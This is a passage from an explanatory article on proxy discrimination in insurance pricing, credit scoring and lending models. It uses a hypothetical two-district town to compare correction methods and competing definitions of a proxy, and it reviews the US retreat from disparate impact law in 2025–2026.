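| Model | Price in North | Price in South | Extra that B pays on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 100 (A), 140 (B) | 120 (A), 160 (B) | 52 | 0 |
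| Unaware | 108 | 152 | 26.4 | 16 |
| Found by search | 111 | 149 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Corrected | 120 | 140 | 12 | 20 |
| Without the district | 130 | 130 | 0 | 27.2 |

The correction raises the typical error by a quarter when predictions are compared with residents' expected costs. Actual claims also depend on luck, since most drivers have no accident in a given year and a few have a very costly one. If luck alone puts a resident's actual claims 100 away from their expected cost, also measured as a typical error, the total error is 101.3 for the unaware model and 102.0 for the corrected one, an increase of 0.7%. The same loss of accuracy can therefore look large or negligible, depending on how predictable the outcome is.

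Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to select unemployed people for help finding work. They found that it could remove proxy effects and still predict better than a model that left out the contentious variables.

### Dropping or coarsening the district

If the insurer drops the district, everyone pays 130 and the gap closes. The district's own effect of 20 also disappears from the price, and members of group A in North pay 30 more than they cost to insure. With the same amount of luck as before, the total error is 103.6, 2.3% above the unaware model's.

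The gap closes completely only because this model has no other input that could encode the group. In 2019 Michigan banned car insurers from using ZIP codes, credit scores and some other non-driving factors. The Markup and Outlier Media, a Detroit news organisation, later found that insurers still charged their highest rates in the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents. Insurers could still use "insurance scores", which also draw on customers' credit information. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports a similar problem in consumer lending. FinRegLab used diagnostic tools to identify the features that drove disparities in credit models, but dropping those features did not make the models less discriminatory.

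Coarsening means replacing a small area with a larger one, such as a full postcode with its first half. Suppose the two groups in each district live on separate streets. A model that uses the street would charge group A 100 and group B 140 in North, and 120 and 160 in South, exactly as if it had a column for the group. Pricing by district instead reduces the gap between the groups' average prices from 52 to 26.4, but raises the typical error from 0 to 16. Pricing the whole town as one area reduces the gap to 0 and raises the error to 27.2. No area size separates the extra cost linked to South from the extra cost linked to group B, so coarsening always removes some of both from the price.

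According to Lindholm and colleagues' 2022 paper, a price set without the protected attribute is less accurate than one based on all the information only to the extent that the other inputs fail to reveal that attribute. Using smaller areas can therefore make a model more accurate partly by better predicting who belongs to which group. An insurer that defends small areas as more accurate should show how much of the improvement remains after correcting for this effect.

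### Measuring the person instead

Sometimes a company can directly measure a factor for which the district is only a rough proxy. Suppose drivers in South cost more because half of the residents in each group park on the street, while everyone in North has a garage. Street parking adds 40 to a driver's cost, which raises the average in South by 20.

An insurer that asks about parking and ignores the district would charge 116 to people with a garage and 172 to people without one. Members of group B would pay 16.8 more than members of group A on average, down from 26.4. The prices would also be more accurate, with a typical error of 18.8 compared with 21.4 for pricing by district. (Both errors leave out luck, and the second is higher than in the table because residents of South now differ in parking as well.)

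But parking is a proxy too. Everyone who parks on the street lives in South, so 80% of them belong to group B, compared with 40% of people with a garage. Group B accounts for 16 of the difference of 56 between the two prices. Applying the correction to the new model gives prices of 120 and 160 and reduces the average gap to 12, the same as before.

Credit scores are a real case in which the result depends mostly on personal records. In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a widely used score, VantageScore, for about 500,000 North Carolina consumers in March 2010. They used 13 facts from each consumer's credit file, such as late payments and the age of the oldest account, which explained 75% of the variation in scores. Adding the racial make-up of the consumer's ZIP code left that figure unchanged. For two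 people with the same 13 facts, the estimated score was about 9 points lower in a ZIP code that was 45.2% Black than in one that was 3.5% Black, on a scale from 300 to 850.

Sandy and colleagues then refitted the model using only 71 ZIP codes where at least 97% of mortgage applicants were white, so that race could hardly affect the weights. For the ZIP codes with the highest Black share of applicants, the new model's predicted scores averaged 658.7, compared with 658.9 from the original model. They conclude that the credit facts were unlikely to be acting as proxies for race in their data. The new model's predicted scores for the whitest ZIP codes still averaged 709, about 50 points higher than for the ZIP codes with the highest Black share.

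The second test is weaker than it looks because it predicts the score, not whether people repaid. VantageScore uses the same formula for everyone, so fitting it in white areas should give much the same weights as anywhere else, even if those weights already reflected race because of the data used to build the formula. In the two-district town, a study of the unaware insurer's prices for group A alone would still show that people in South pay 44 more. Testing whether the score's weights reflect race would require records of who repaid their loans.

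### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many different models can predict almost equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Developers can therefore build many candidates and choose one with a smaller gap between groups. Such a model is often called a less discriminatory algorithm. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies this idea to COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and argues that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists with no loss of performance.

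In the town, a small change in prices can narrow the gap between the groups with little loss of accuracy. The unaware prices of 108 and 152 are the most accurate ones that depend only on the district, but prices close to them are almost as accurate. Charging 111 and 149 raises the typical error by less than 2% and narrows the gap by 14%. Each further step reduces accuracy by more than the last. A model with many inputs offers more ways to narrow the gap, because its designers can shift weight between variables that predict the outcome about equally well but differ in how closely they track race.

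Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured what a company can gain by retraining the same kind of model with different random choices. They trained about 4 million models on public credit and housing data. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The biggest exception was the random forest method on mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

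Hays and colleagues also offer a rule for when to stop training new models. A company decides how much reducing the gap is worth, and stops when the expected gain from another model no longer covers the cost of training it. The company can't know the expected gain exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. These figures come from samples of 3,000 records, and they expect smaller gains for lenders with hundreds of thousands. They also warn that the model with the smallest gap in a small test sample may do worse on new people.

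Random retraining is one way to search for a less discriminatory model. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, instead set hard limits on a model's error rates and look for the smallest gap between groups within those limits. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also compares different types of model, testing them on mortgage lending.

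Lenders already do some of this, though their effort varies widely. Some people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), other lenders accept any alternative within the original model's margin of statistical error, or any that beats the model they used before. A 2% tolerance is hard to interpret unless the lender explains how it measures performance. In the town, the corrected prices fall outside that tolerance when the error leaves out luck and well within it when luck is included.

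A search for a less discriminatory model chooses models by their results, so it doesn't directly remove the proxy effect. At prices of 111 and 149, South still pays 38 more, and the district's own cost accounts for only 20 of that. A search also changes individual outcomes. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person.

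### Objections to the correction

The correction needs data that many companies don't have. Sandy and colleagues note that American lenders generally may not collect a borrower's race except for mortgages. Companies may not want to collect it even where they legally can. Robert Cheetham, who created the predictive policing system HunchLab, told The Markup that his team left race out because including it would have been hard to justify to the public.

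A company may not need to know every customer's protected attribute to correct a model for proxies. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, designed a neural network that learns from all customers but needs the attribute for only some of them. On invented data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's attribute was known, and much more accurate when most were missing. They suggest that insurers could offer discounts to customers who volunteer the information. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the correction to attributes altered to preserve privacy. A company can also estimate race from names and addresses, but this introduces its own errors.

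The problem is harder to fix when segregation is extreme. If everyone in South belonged to group B, the insurer would have no records of group A there and could not separate the district's effect on cost from the group's. It would have to drop the district from its model or assume that the difference between the groups is the same in both places, which its data could not confirm.

Insurers also have a commercial objection to the correction. Members of group B cost 156 on average but pay only 143.2 under the unaware model. The correction lowers their average payment to 136, so members of group A subsidise them more. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found a similar pattern in real loans. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, so the lender's prices understated Black borrowers' risk. Using race in the risk model would have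 fixed that but broken fair-lending law.

Competition makes the problem worse. If one insurer charged the corrected prices and a rival charged 108 in North, customers in North would leave for the rival. The first insurer would be left with customers in South, who pay 140 but cost 152 on average, and would lose an average of 12 on each. The correction is therefore much easier to sustain if every insurer has to use it. Research on French car insurance cited by The Markup found that consumers were better off overall when fair-pricing methods such as this one applied to the whole market.

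People who want equal outcomes object for the opposite reason, since group B still pays 12 more. Lindholm and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that neither removing proxy effects nor equalising average prices guarantees the other. To equalise the averages in the town while keeping the difference of 20 between districts, the insurer would have to charge members of group B 12 less than their neighbours, which means pricing by group. Insurers with different mixes of customers would need different adjustments, so the same person could get very different quotes that no one could explain to them.

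The correction can widen a gap. Suppose belonging to group B lowered the cost by 40 instead of raising it. The unaware prices would be 92 in North and 88 in South, so group B would pay 2.4 less than group A on average. The corrected prices would be 80 and 100, so group B would pay 12 more on average. Whether a remaining gap is wrongful is a separate question.

The correction also treats the district's own 20 as a legitimate charge. Lindholm and colleagues say in their 2022 paper that they don't try to correct "historical or current injustices", and they take the list of protected attributes as given by law. If South costs more to insure because lenders refused mortgages there for decades and its houses never got garages, the 20 is a real cost to the insurer and also a result of discrimination. Adding inputs can increase the share that counts as legitimate. If members of group B drive older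 cars and the insurer adds the car's age to the model, part of the 40 becomes the cost of an old car, and the correction leaves that part in the price.

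## When does using a proxy amount to discrimination?

After the correction in the two-district town, members of group B still paid 12 more on average than members of group A. Whether that is wrong depends partly on whether the district is a proxy for group membership, and people disagree about what makes something a proxy. The simplest definition, any variable that correlates with race, would include almost everything. In a file of 100,000 customers, a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant, though it accounts for only 0.01% of the variation. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features as proxies that have little to do with race.

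The correlation also depends on which people you count. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring tool worldwide but its customers use it mostly in Atlanta, there is no single correct correlation to use.

Requiring a strong correlation doesn't solve the problem either. A genetic test for the sickle cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia doesn't need to know the patient's race. Tschantz finds it odd to call this proxy discrimination, however strong the correlation.

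### Capacity and use

Tschantz distinguishes proxy capacity (how well a feature predicts the protected attribute) from proxy use (whether the feature influences the model's output). Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that software can often work out skin colour from a photograph of a face. But not every program that processes such photographs uses that information to anyone's disadvantage.

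Tschantz adds five further elements, and three cases show what they contribute.

A flood insurer in the town sets its prices by postcode. A river runs past South, where 2% of homes flood each year, compared with 0.5% in North. Within each area, the risk is the same whichever group lives in the home. Group B's average risk is 1.7% and group A's is 0.8%, so members of group B pay about twice as much on average.

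A lender uses the crime rates of two districts, North and South, to decide on loans. Residents have a 4% chance of default, plus 2 percentage points if they live in South, where burglaries cost people money, and 6 points if they belong to group B, whose members have less in savings because employers long paid them less. The lender can't see savings, only that 5.2% of borrowers in North default, compared with 10.8% in South.

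The third case is Earnest's use of college default rates in student loan refinancing, which Massachusetts alleged had hurt Black and Hispanic applicants.

| Element | Meaning | Flood postcode | Crime rate in lending | College default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature predicts the protected attribute | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Proxy use | The feature affects the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
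| Target unused | The model doesn't use the attribute itself | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Bottom line impact | Results differ between groups | Yes | Yes | Alleged |
| Consequential | Using the feature causes that difference | Yes | Yes | Alleged |
| Substituting | The model uses the feature because it lacks the attribute | No | Partly | Not known |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it predicts the attribute | No | Partly | Not known |

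Tschantz treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree. The more elements hold, and the more strongly, the better the term fits. The elements make a good checklist, but the checklist has no cut-off, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to allow or forbid the flood insurer's prices.

### Looking inside the model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) offers a more exact definition. A model uses a proxy for race if some intermediate step in its calculation both predicts race and influences the result. The definition covers the steps because results alone can mislead. A bank might sort postcodes by race but hide it by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan, who will mostly turn them down. Its offers would then show no link with race. Another bank might accept applicants from one mostly white and one mostly Black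 postcode. This is not proxy use, because no step in its calculation separates the races.

The association has to work in both directions, so the step must predict race and race must predict the step. Otherwise, any long list of inputs that together reveal race would count as a proxy, even if the model used them for something else. Datta and colleagues measure the strength on a scale from 0 to 1:

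strength = 1 − (*H*(step | race) + *H*(race | step)) ÷ *H*(step, race)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H*(race | step) is the uncertainty about race left once the step is known, and *H*(step, race) is the uncertainty about both together. For district and group in the town, the strength is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72) ÷ 1.72, or 0.16, although guessing a person's group from their district is right 80% of the time.

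They measure a step's influence as the chance that the result changes when the step's value is replaced with its value for another randomly chosen person. If the price depends only on the district, that chance is 50%. If the district affects the result only for the fifth of loan applicants who are borderline, the chance is 10%.

An auditor has to choose a minimum for both measures. With a minimum strength of 0.1, the flood postcode and the crime rate both count as proxies, and with 0.2 neither does. The measures can't separate the two cases because both variables only distinguish North from South. Datta and colleagues have a person judge whether each proxy use is acceptable, for instance because of a business need.

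Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy by causes instead. As *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* explains their definition, a proxy is something that race affects, that correlates with race, and that should not affect the prediction. A model is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values *p* and *p*′ of the proxy,

P(*Ŷ* | do(proxy = *p*)) = P(*Ŷ* | do(proxy = *p*′))

*Ŷ* is the model's output, and "do" means changing the recorded value of the proxy rather than selecting people who already have that value. If changing residents' recorded area from North to South changes their prices, the insurer fails the test. All three cases fail if race affects where people live and study.

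The definition also covers indirect effects. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a hiring model gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Software engineering students gain that experience at university, so changing an applicant's degree subject would still change the score.

But a proxy need not be an effect of the protected attribute. Tschantz gives the example of an employer who avoids workers with high health costs by hiring people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. Similarly, a family's ethnic origin and its address may both be explained by grandparents who came from one country to work at the docks. The address is then not an effect of ethnicity, so the definition would miss it. And since the definition covers only things that "should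 not" affect the prediction, a flood insurer can escape it by denying that this is true of postcodes.

### Asking why the variable is useful

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact. A neutral practice qualifies if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful "at least in part" because it does so.

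In one example, a life insurer's model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have these variants in the family. If the model also included customers' genetic risk, membership would no longer predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more, because it would predict claims just as well after the insurer controlled for race.

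The main argument for this definition is that lawmakers sometimes ban the use of a trait even though it predicts costs. If a model can infer that trait from other data, the same people suffer the same outcomes as they would without the ban, even if nobody intends it.

Controlling for group leaves the difference in flood risk between the districts at 1.5 points, so the flood postcode is not a proxy here. For the crime rate, the difference in defaults shrinks from 5.6 points to 2, so 64% of it comes from group membership. That is enough for the crime rate to qualify if "in part" is taken literally. But Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that all of a variable's predictive power come from its link with the protected trait. On that reading, the crime rate would not qualify.

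Nobody has published such a test of Earnest's scorecard. If the college default rate didn't help predict whether graduates repay, Earnest would have gained nothing from the rate's link with race, and any harm would be ordinary disparate impact. Oddly, then, a variable can avoid the label of proxy discrimination under this definition because it is useless for prediction.

The test can also be hard to run. Tschantz notes that if two variables predict the outcome equally well, some methods split the weight between them, and each then looks like a proxy for the other. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which variable is the proxy.

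### History, intention and message

Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, objects that Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination leaves out a case many people would want to include. In this case, a bank's algorithm uses ZIP codes to predict repayment and shuts out Black and Latino borrowers, though nobody intended it. ZIP codes also track wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race.

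In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), which Hellman quotes, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defines a proxy by its history. A feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does ultimately because of discrimination against the protected group. Johnson calls today's correlation between the feature and the group a "red herring". This definition explains why using ZIP codes in lending seems more troubling than using the sickle cell test, though both correlate with race.

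The crime rate counts as a proxy under this definition, because low pay meant that many members of group B could afford to live only in South. The college default rate probably counts too, if past discrimination helps to explain who studies where. The flood postcode counts if deed covenants kept group B off the higher ground, but not if group B's ancestors were fishing families who chose to live by the river. The insurer's data would look the same in either case, so an auditor who has only the dataset couldn't apply Johnson's definition.

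Hellman objects that the history test fails to cover the Facebook group for people with a genetic condition, because they would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

Under American constitutional law, a neutral variable counts as a proxy for race only if someone chose it in order to reach people of a particular race. None of the three cases clearly qualifies, and machine learning models almost never would, since an algorithm picks variables without intending to exclude anyone. But the test can also cover well-meant choices, such as a university's preference for students whose parents didn't attend college, if its purpose is to admit more Black and Latino students. Culver (2025), in *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, an article for the Pacific Legal Foundation, accuses schools and public bodies of using ZIP codes and income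 as proxies for race.

Hellman thinks the statistical, historical and intentional accounts all describe ways people use the word "proxy", and that no fact about language can settle which is right. For her, the important question is when people should treat using a variable as if it were using race. Treating it that way doesn't make the use wrong in every case, but the user then needs as strong a justification as for using race openly.

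Hellman's own answer depends on why the law protects some traits and not others. She argues that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than doing so by the first letter of their surname. In her view, a variable is therefore a proxy if race or sex is among the causes of the result and using the variable sends a similarly demeaning message. A model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. A preference for first-generation students is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to increase diversity. ZIP codes in lending are a closer case, but Hellman considers them a plausible proxy because people know about redlining.

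By the same reasoning, the crime rate is a plausible proxy in lending, while flood prices that follow a river probably aren't. The answer could vary by college. Marking down a historically Black college would send much the same message as marking down Black applicants, but marking down a college that few people associate with any race would not. Hellman's test is therefore hard to apply to a column of default rates that covers both kinds of college.

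### A comparative legal test

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a test for courts in which a model passes if no equally accurate alternative has less "proxy power". Proxy power combines how strongly each variable correlates with the protected attribute and how much it contributes to the prediction. For example, two lending models might both be 95% accurate. One uses credit scores, income and age and has a proxy power of 0.08 for race, while the other uses data such as the customer's device and email address and has a proxy power of 0.05. Under this test, the lender should use the second. Where accuracy differs slightly, lawmakers could cap proxy power. Fagan would also restrict variables that stand in almost perfectly for a protected attribute, such as attendance at a high school with pupils of only one race, if other variables can do the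 same job.

Under this test, all three cases depend on what alternatives to the proxy are available. The flood insurer might measure each home's height above the river. The loan company could ask about savings, and a refinancing lender can look at several years of the applicant's own repayments.

One of Fagan's methods for measuring proxy power is unsound, however. A statistician fits the model, adds race, and checks how much more of the variation in repayment the model explains. A smaller increase supposedly means less proxy power. But the better the model's variables already reveal race, the less race can add. In one of Fagan's examples, a bank predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts. Together they explain all the variation, but only because they reveal divorce. Adding marital status would explain nothing more, so this method would give two perfect proxies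 a proxy power of zero. Fagan's other method, which multiplies each variable's correlation with the protected attribute by its importance, would detect them.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Definition | Flood postcode | Crime rate in lending | College default rate | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | No | No | Probably not | Whether someone chose the variable to reach the group |
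| Datta and colleagues | Weak proxy use | Weak proxy use | Not known | The minimum strength, then a person's judgement |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether race affects where people live or study, and whether the variable should count |
| Prince and Schwarcz | No | Yes, in part | Not known | How well the variable predicts after controlling for race |
| Tschantz | 5 of 7 elements | 7 of 7, two only partly | 5 likely or alleged | A matter of degree |
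| Johnson | Depends on the town's past | Yes | Probably | Whether discrimination explains whom the variable picks out |
| Hellman | Probably not | Plausibly | For some colleges | Whether using it sends a message like that of using race |
| Fagan | Fails if house heights predict as well | Fails if savings predict as well | Fails if repayment records predict as well | The available alternatives |

The definitions disagree most clearly about the flood postcode. Kilbertus and colleagues count its use as discrimination because race affects where people live. Prince and Schwarcz don't, because the river would make the postcode useful even if race had no effect on anything. The intention test is the only one under which using the crime rate isn't discrimination.

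*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the disagreement arises because no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy, so someone always has to make a political judgement. American courts have treated ancestry and location as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles that people strongly associate with Black Americans. Programmers now make similar choices when they decide which columns to delete, usually without having to defend them. The three cases partly support this argument. Data can show how much of the crime rate's usefulness comes from group membership, but not whether a share of 64% is too much.

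### If the variable predicts real risk, what is the wrong?

Twice as many borrowers default in South as in North, and the lender did not cause the defaults in either area. It may reasonably ask why it should lend as if the two figures were equal.

Accuracy alone can't justify using the crime rate, because the same argument would justify using race. In the town, 11.6% of group B default, compared with 4.4% of group A, so group membership predicts default better than the district does. Laws against discrimination still forbid the lender to use group membership.

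The lender's objection is much stronger for the part of the risk unrelated to group membership, which is all of the flood risk and 2 of the 5.6 points in the loan case. Some people would object even to those 2 points. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) cites an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones, and describes the reply that segregation, redlining and lack of investment produced the difference.

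The lender can answer that it did not redline anyone, and that the state, not its other customers, should pay any compensation. That is a fair point about who should pay, but a weaker defence of refusing loans, because refusals make it harder for people in South to repair or buy homes, which keeps the district poor. Charging more for flood risk is easier to defend, since it also discourages people from building where homes will flood.

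The legal scholars Alexander and Cole take a more lenient view of hidden proxies, according to Tschantz. They think the law bans even rational racial discrimination partly to catch the irrational kind, and partly because the open use of race reinforces contempt. An unnoticed proxy does not reinforce contempt, so they hesitate to condemn it. They admit that this is uncomfortable, because it rewards ignorance and becomes hard to defend once the company learns why the variable works. Westreich and Grimmelmann would instead make an employer show that its model's scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it, which would give employers a reason to look for hidden proxies.

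### Can race be separated from neighbourhood?

Controlling for race assumes that race and neighbourhood are different things. Hellman explains that the philosopher Lily Hu disputes this. On Hu's view, some of the patterns a model finds are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. Living in a segregated neighbourhood could be one of them, in which case a postcode would be part of race and not a substitute for it. The definition of Kilbertus and colleagues would then fail, because a cause must be distinct from its effect.

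*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* supports a similar argument with the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who had served in the US military and applied for citizenship when the law reserved it largely for white people. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" born in Punjab was white, and the Court ruled that he was not. Caste, ancestry and birthplace helped to decide his race. Removing the effect of race from a model's inputs gives a colour-blind result only if one ignores that officials used inputs like these to assign race.

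The problem also affects the common idea that discrimination occurs when the outcome would have been different had the person's race or sex been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces this idea through social science, computer science and American law. The result depends on how much else changes along with race. If only the group of a loan applicant in South changes, the lender's decision stays the same. If the applicant's savings and address, which group membership has shaped, also change, the decision may well be different.

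Hellman replies that if an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, the law should treat the refusal as disability discrimination whether a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. The same could apply to neighbourhoods and race. She concedes that this doesn't settle every case, since some things that Hu would include in race may not count as proxies on a given definition.

*Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?* (Singh and Wodak 2024) gives another reason to think that discrimination can be identified without a theory of race. If an employer rejects a white applicant because they mistakenly believe the applicant is Black, that is racial discrimination. The explanation for the discrimination should be the same as when the employer is right, so the victim's actual race can't be the best one. By this reasoning, a lender that avoided South because it saw South as group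 B's district would also racially discriminate against the 200 members of group A who live there. The argument doesn't easily apply to an unaware model, which has no beliefs about anyone's race, unless the people who run it keep a variable because of such beliefs.

If Hu's view applied to every variable that race has shaped, income, savings and credit records would also be part of race, and a lender could use almost nothing. Even someone who accepts her view needs a further reason to forbid the crime rate and allow savings. One possible reason is that savings are the applicant's own, while a crime rate mostly describes what other people did.

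## What does the law say about neutral variables that track race?

American courts can often decide a case about a crime rate or a postcode without settling what a proxy is. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to show that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another, and the court then considers whether the company had a good enough reason for the rule. Since April 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing from such cases. Intent, including the intent to help a group, therefore matters more in American law than it did.

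### How a disparate impact case works

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The Supreme Court held that such requirements can be illegal if they disproportionately exclude a protected group and have no demonstrable link to job performance, even if the employer means no harm. Part of the evidence was an aggregate statistic from the 1960 census, which showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

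Congress wrote the burdens of proof into employment law in 1991. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a similar test for housing, with three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group, or predictably will.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

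Lawyers call this burden-shifting, because the duty to prove something passes from one side to the other.

The lender in the two-district town, who used the crime rate, shows how the steps fit together. Suppose it refuses everyone in South. Group B defaulted more often because its members had less in savings, so suppose also that 40% of group B and 10% of group A have no savings, in both districts, and that having none adds 20 percentage points to a person's chance of default. These figures reproduce the earlier default rates of 5.2% in North and 10.8% in South. If everyone in town applies, two possible rules give these results:

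| | Refuse everyone in South | Refuse everyone without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 80% | 90% |
| Group B approved | 20% | 60% |
| Loans made | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of borrowers who default | 5.2% | 2.9% |

At the first step, the claimant points to approval rates of 80% and 20%. The lender answers that people in South default twice as often. The claimant then points to the savings rule, which narrows the gap and leads to more loans and fewer defaults. Unless checking savings were very expensive, the lender would probably lose. Real cases are rarely this easy, because a less discriminatory alternative is usually somewhat less accurate, and someone has to decide how much lost accuracy is acceptable.

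The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*, but limited them. A Dallas group had complained that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court said that a statistical gap is not enough and that the claimant must identify the policy that causes it. This is much harder when a model combines hundreds of inputs, several of which carry the same information, than when a lender refuses to lend in a whole district.

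### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Critics of the doctrine say it presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ and keeps businesses from deciding on merit. The order's effect depends on where each law's disparate impact test comes from, because agencies can repeal their own regulations but not acts of Congress.

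| Field | Law | Source of the effects test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Supreme Court (1971) and Congress (1991) | Workers can still sue, but the president has told agencies not to rely on it |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court's reading of the Act (2015) | People can still sue, but HUD proposes to withdraw its rule |
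| Credit of all kinds | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Federal regulation (1977) | Regulators removed it in July 2026, and two lawsuits challenge the removal |
| Programmes with federal funding | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Agencies' regulations | Several departments have removed it |

The order has affected Title VI most directly. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the statute bans only intentional discrimination and that private individuals can't sue under the regulations against discriminatory effects. Only the agencies could enforce those regulations, so repealing them ends the protection. The Justice Department repealed its regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department acted on 23 July, without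 public comment, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports, and the health department did the same a day later.

The Federal Trade Commission, which sued CompuCredit in 2008, has also given up cases based on disparate impact. It argues that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

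The law on housing is less settled. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its 2013 test and leave the matter to the courts. It argued that the regulation no longer reflected case law and that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. For the same reason, the deletion would have limited effect, since claims under the Fair Housing Act would continue under the 2015 judgment. HUD also tried to change the test in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the change before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

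On 10 August 2026, HUD still called the January text a proposal and added a plan to remove the effects test from its Title VI regulations too. Comments on that plan closed on 9 October (Williams 2026, *Memo to Members*), and HUD does not appear to have finalised either proposal since.

### Credit without an effects test

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, went further than HUD. Its official commentary used to warn lenders that the Act might forbid a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect on a protected group, unless the practice met "a legitimate business need" that could not reasonably be met as well by less disparate means. In a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, the CFPB deleted this warning and said that the Act contains no effects test.

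Lenders still may not use neutral criteria that work as proxies for protected characteristics if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, presented the rule change as part of removing race-based policies from government. Lenders will now face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

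Under this rule, the lender that refuses everyone in South would probably be safe, even though a better alternative exists. It might be safe even if it tests its model, learns that group B is losing out, and keeps the crime rate because it predicts default. In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that preferred veterans for state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court reasoned that intent means choosing a rule "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts read the CFPB's wording the same way, a claimant would have to prove that the lender kept the crime rate in order to keep group B out, not just that it knew about the proxy.

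The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The old commentary covered "acts or practices", while the new one covers only statements and images that a lender directs at applicants or possible applicants. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, decisions about where to put branches or advertisements no longer count by themselves. So a bank would not break this provision just by closing its branch in South, whatever the effect on group B. Intentional redlining remains illegal under other laws.

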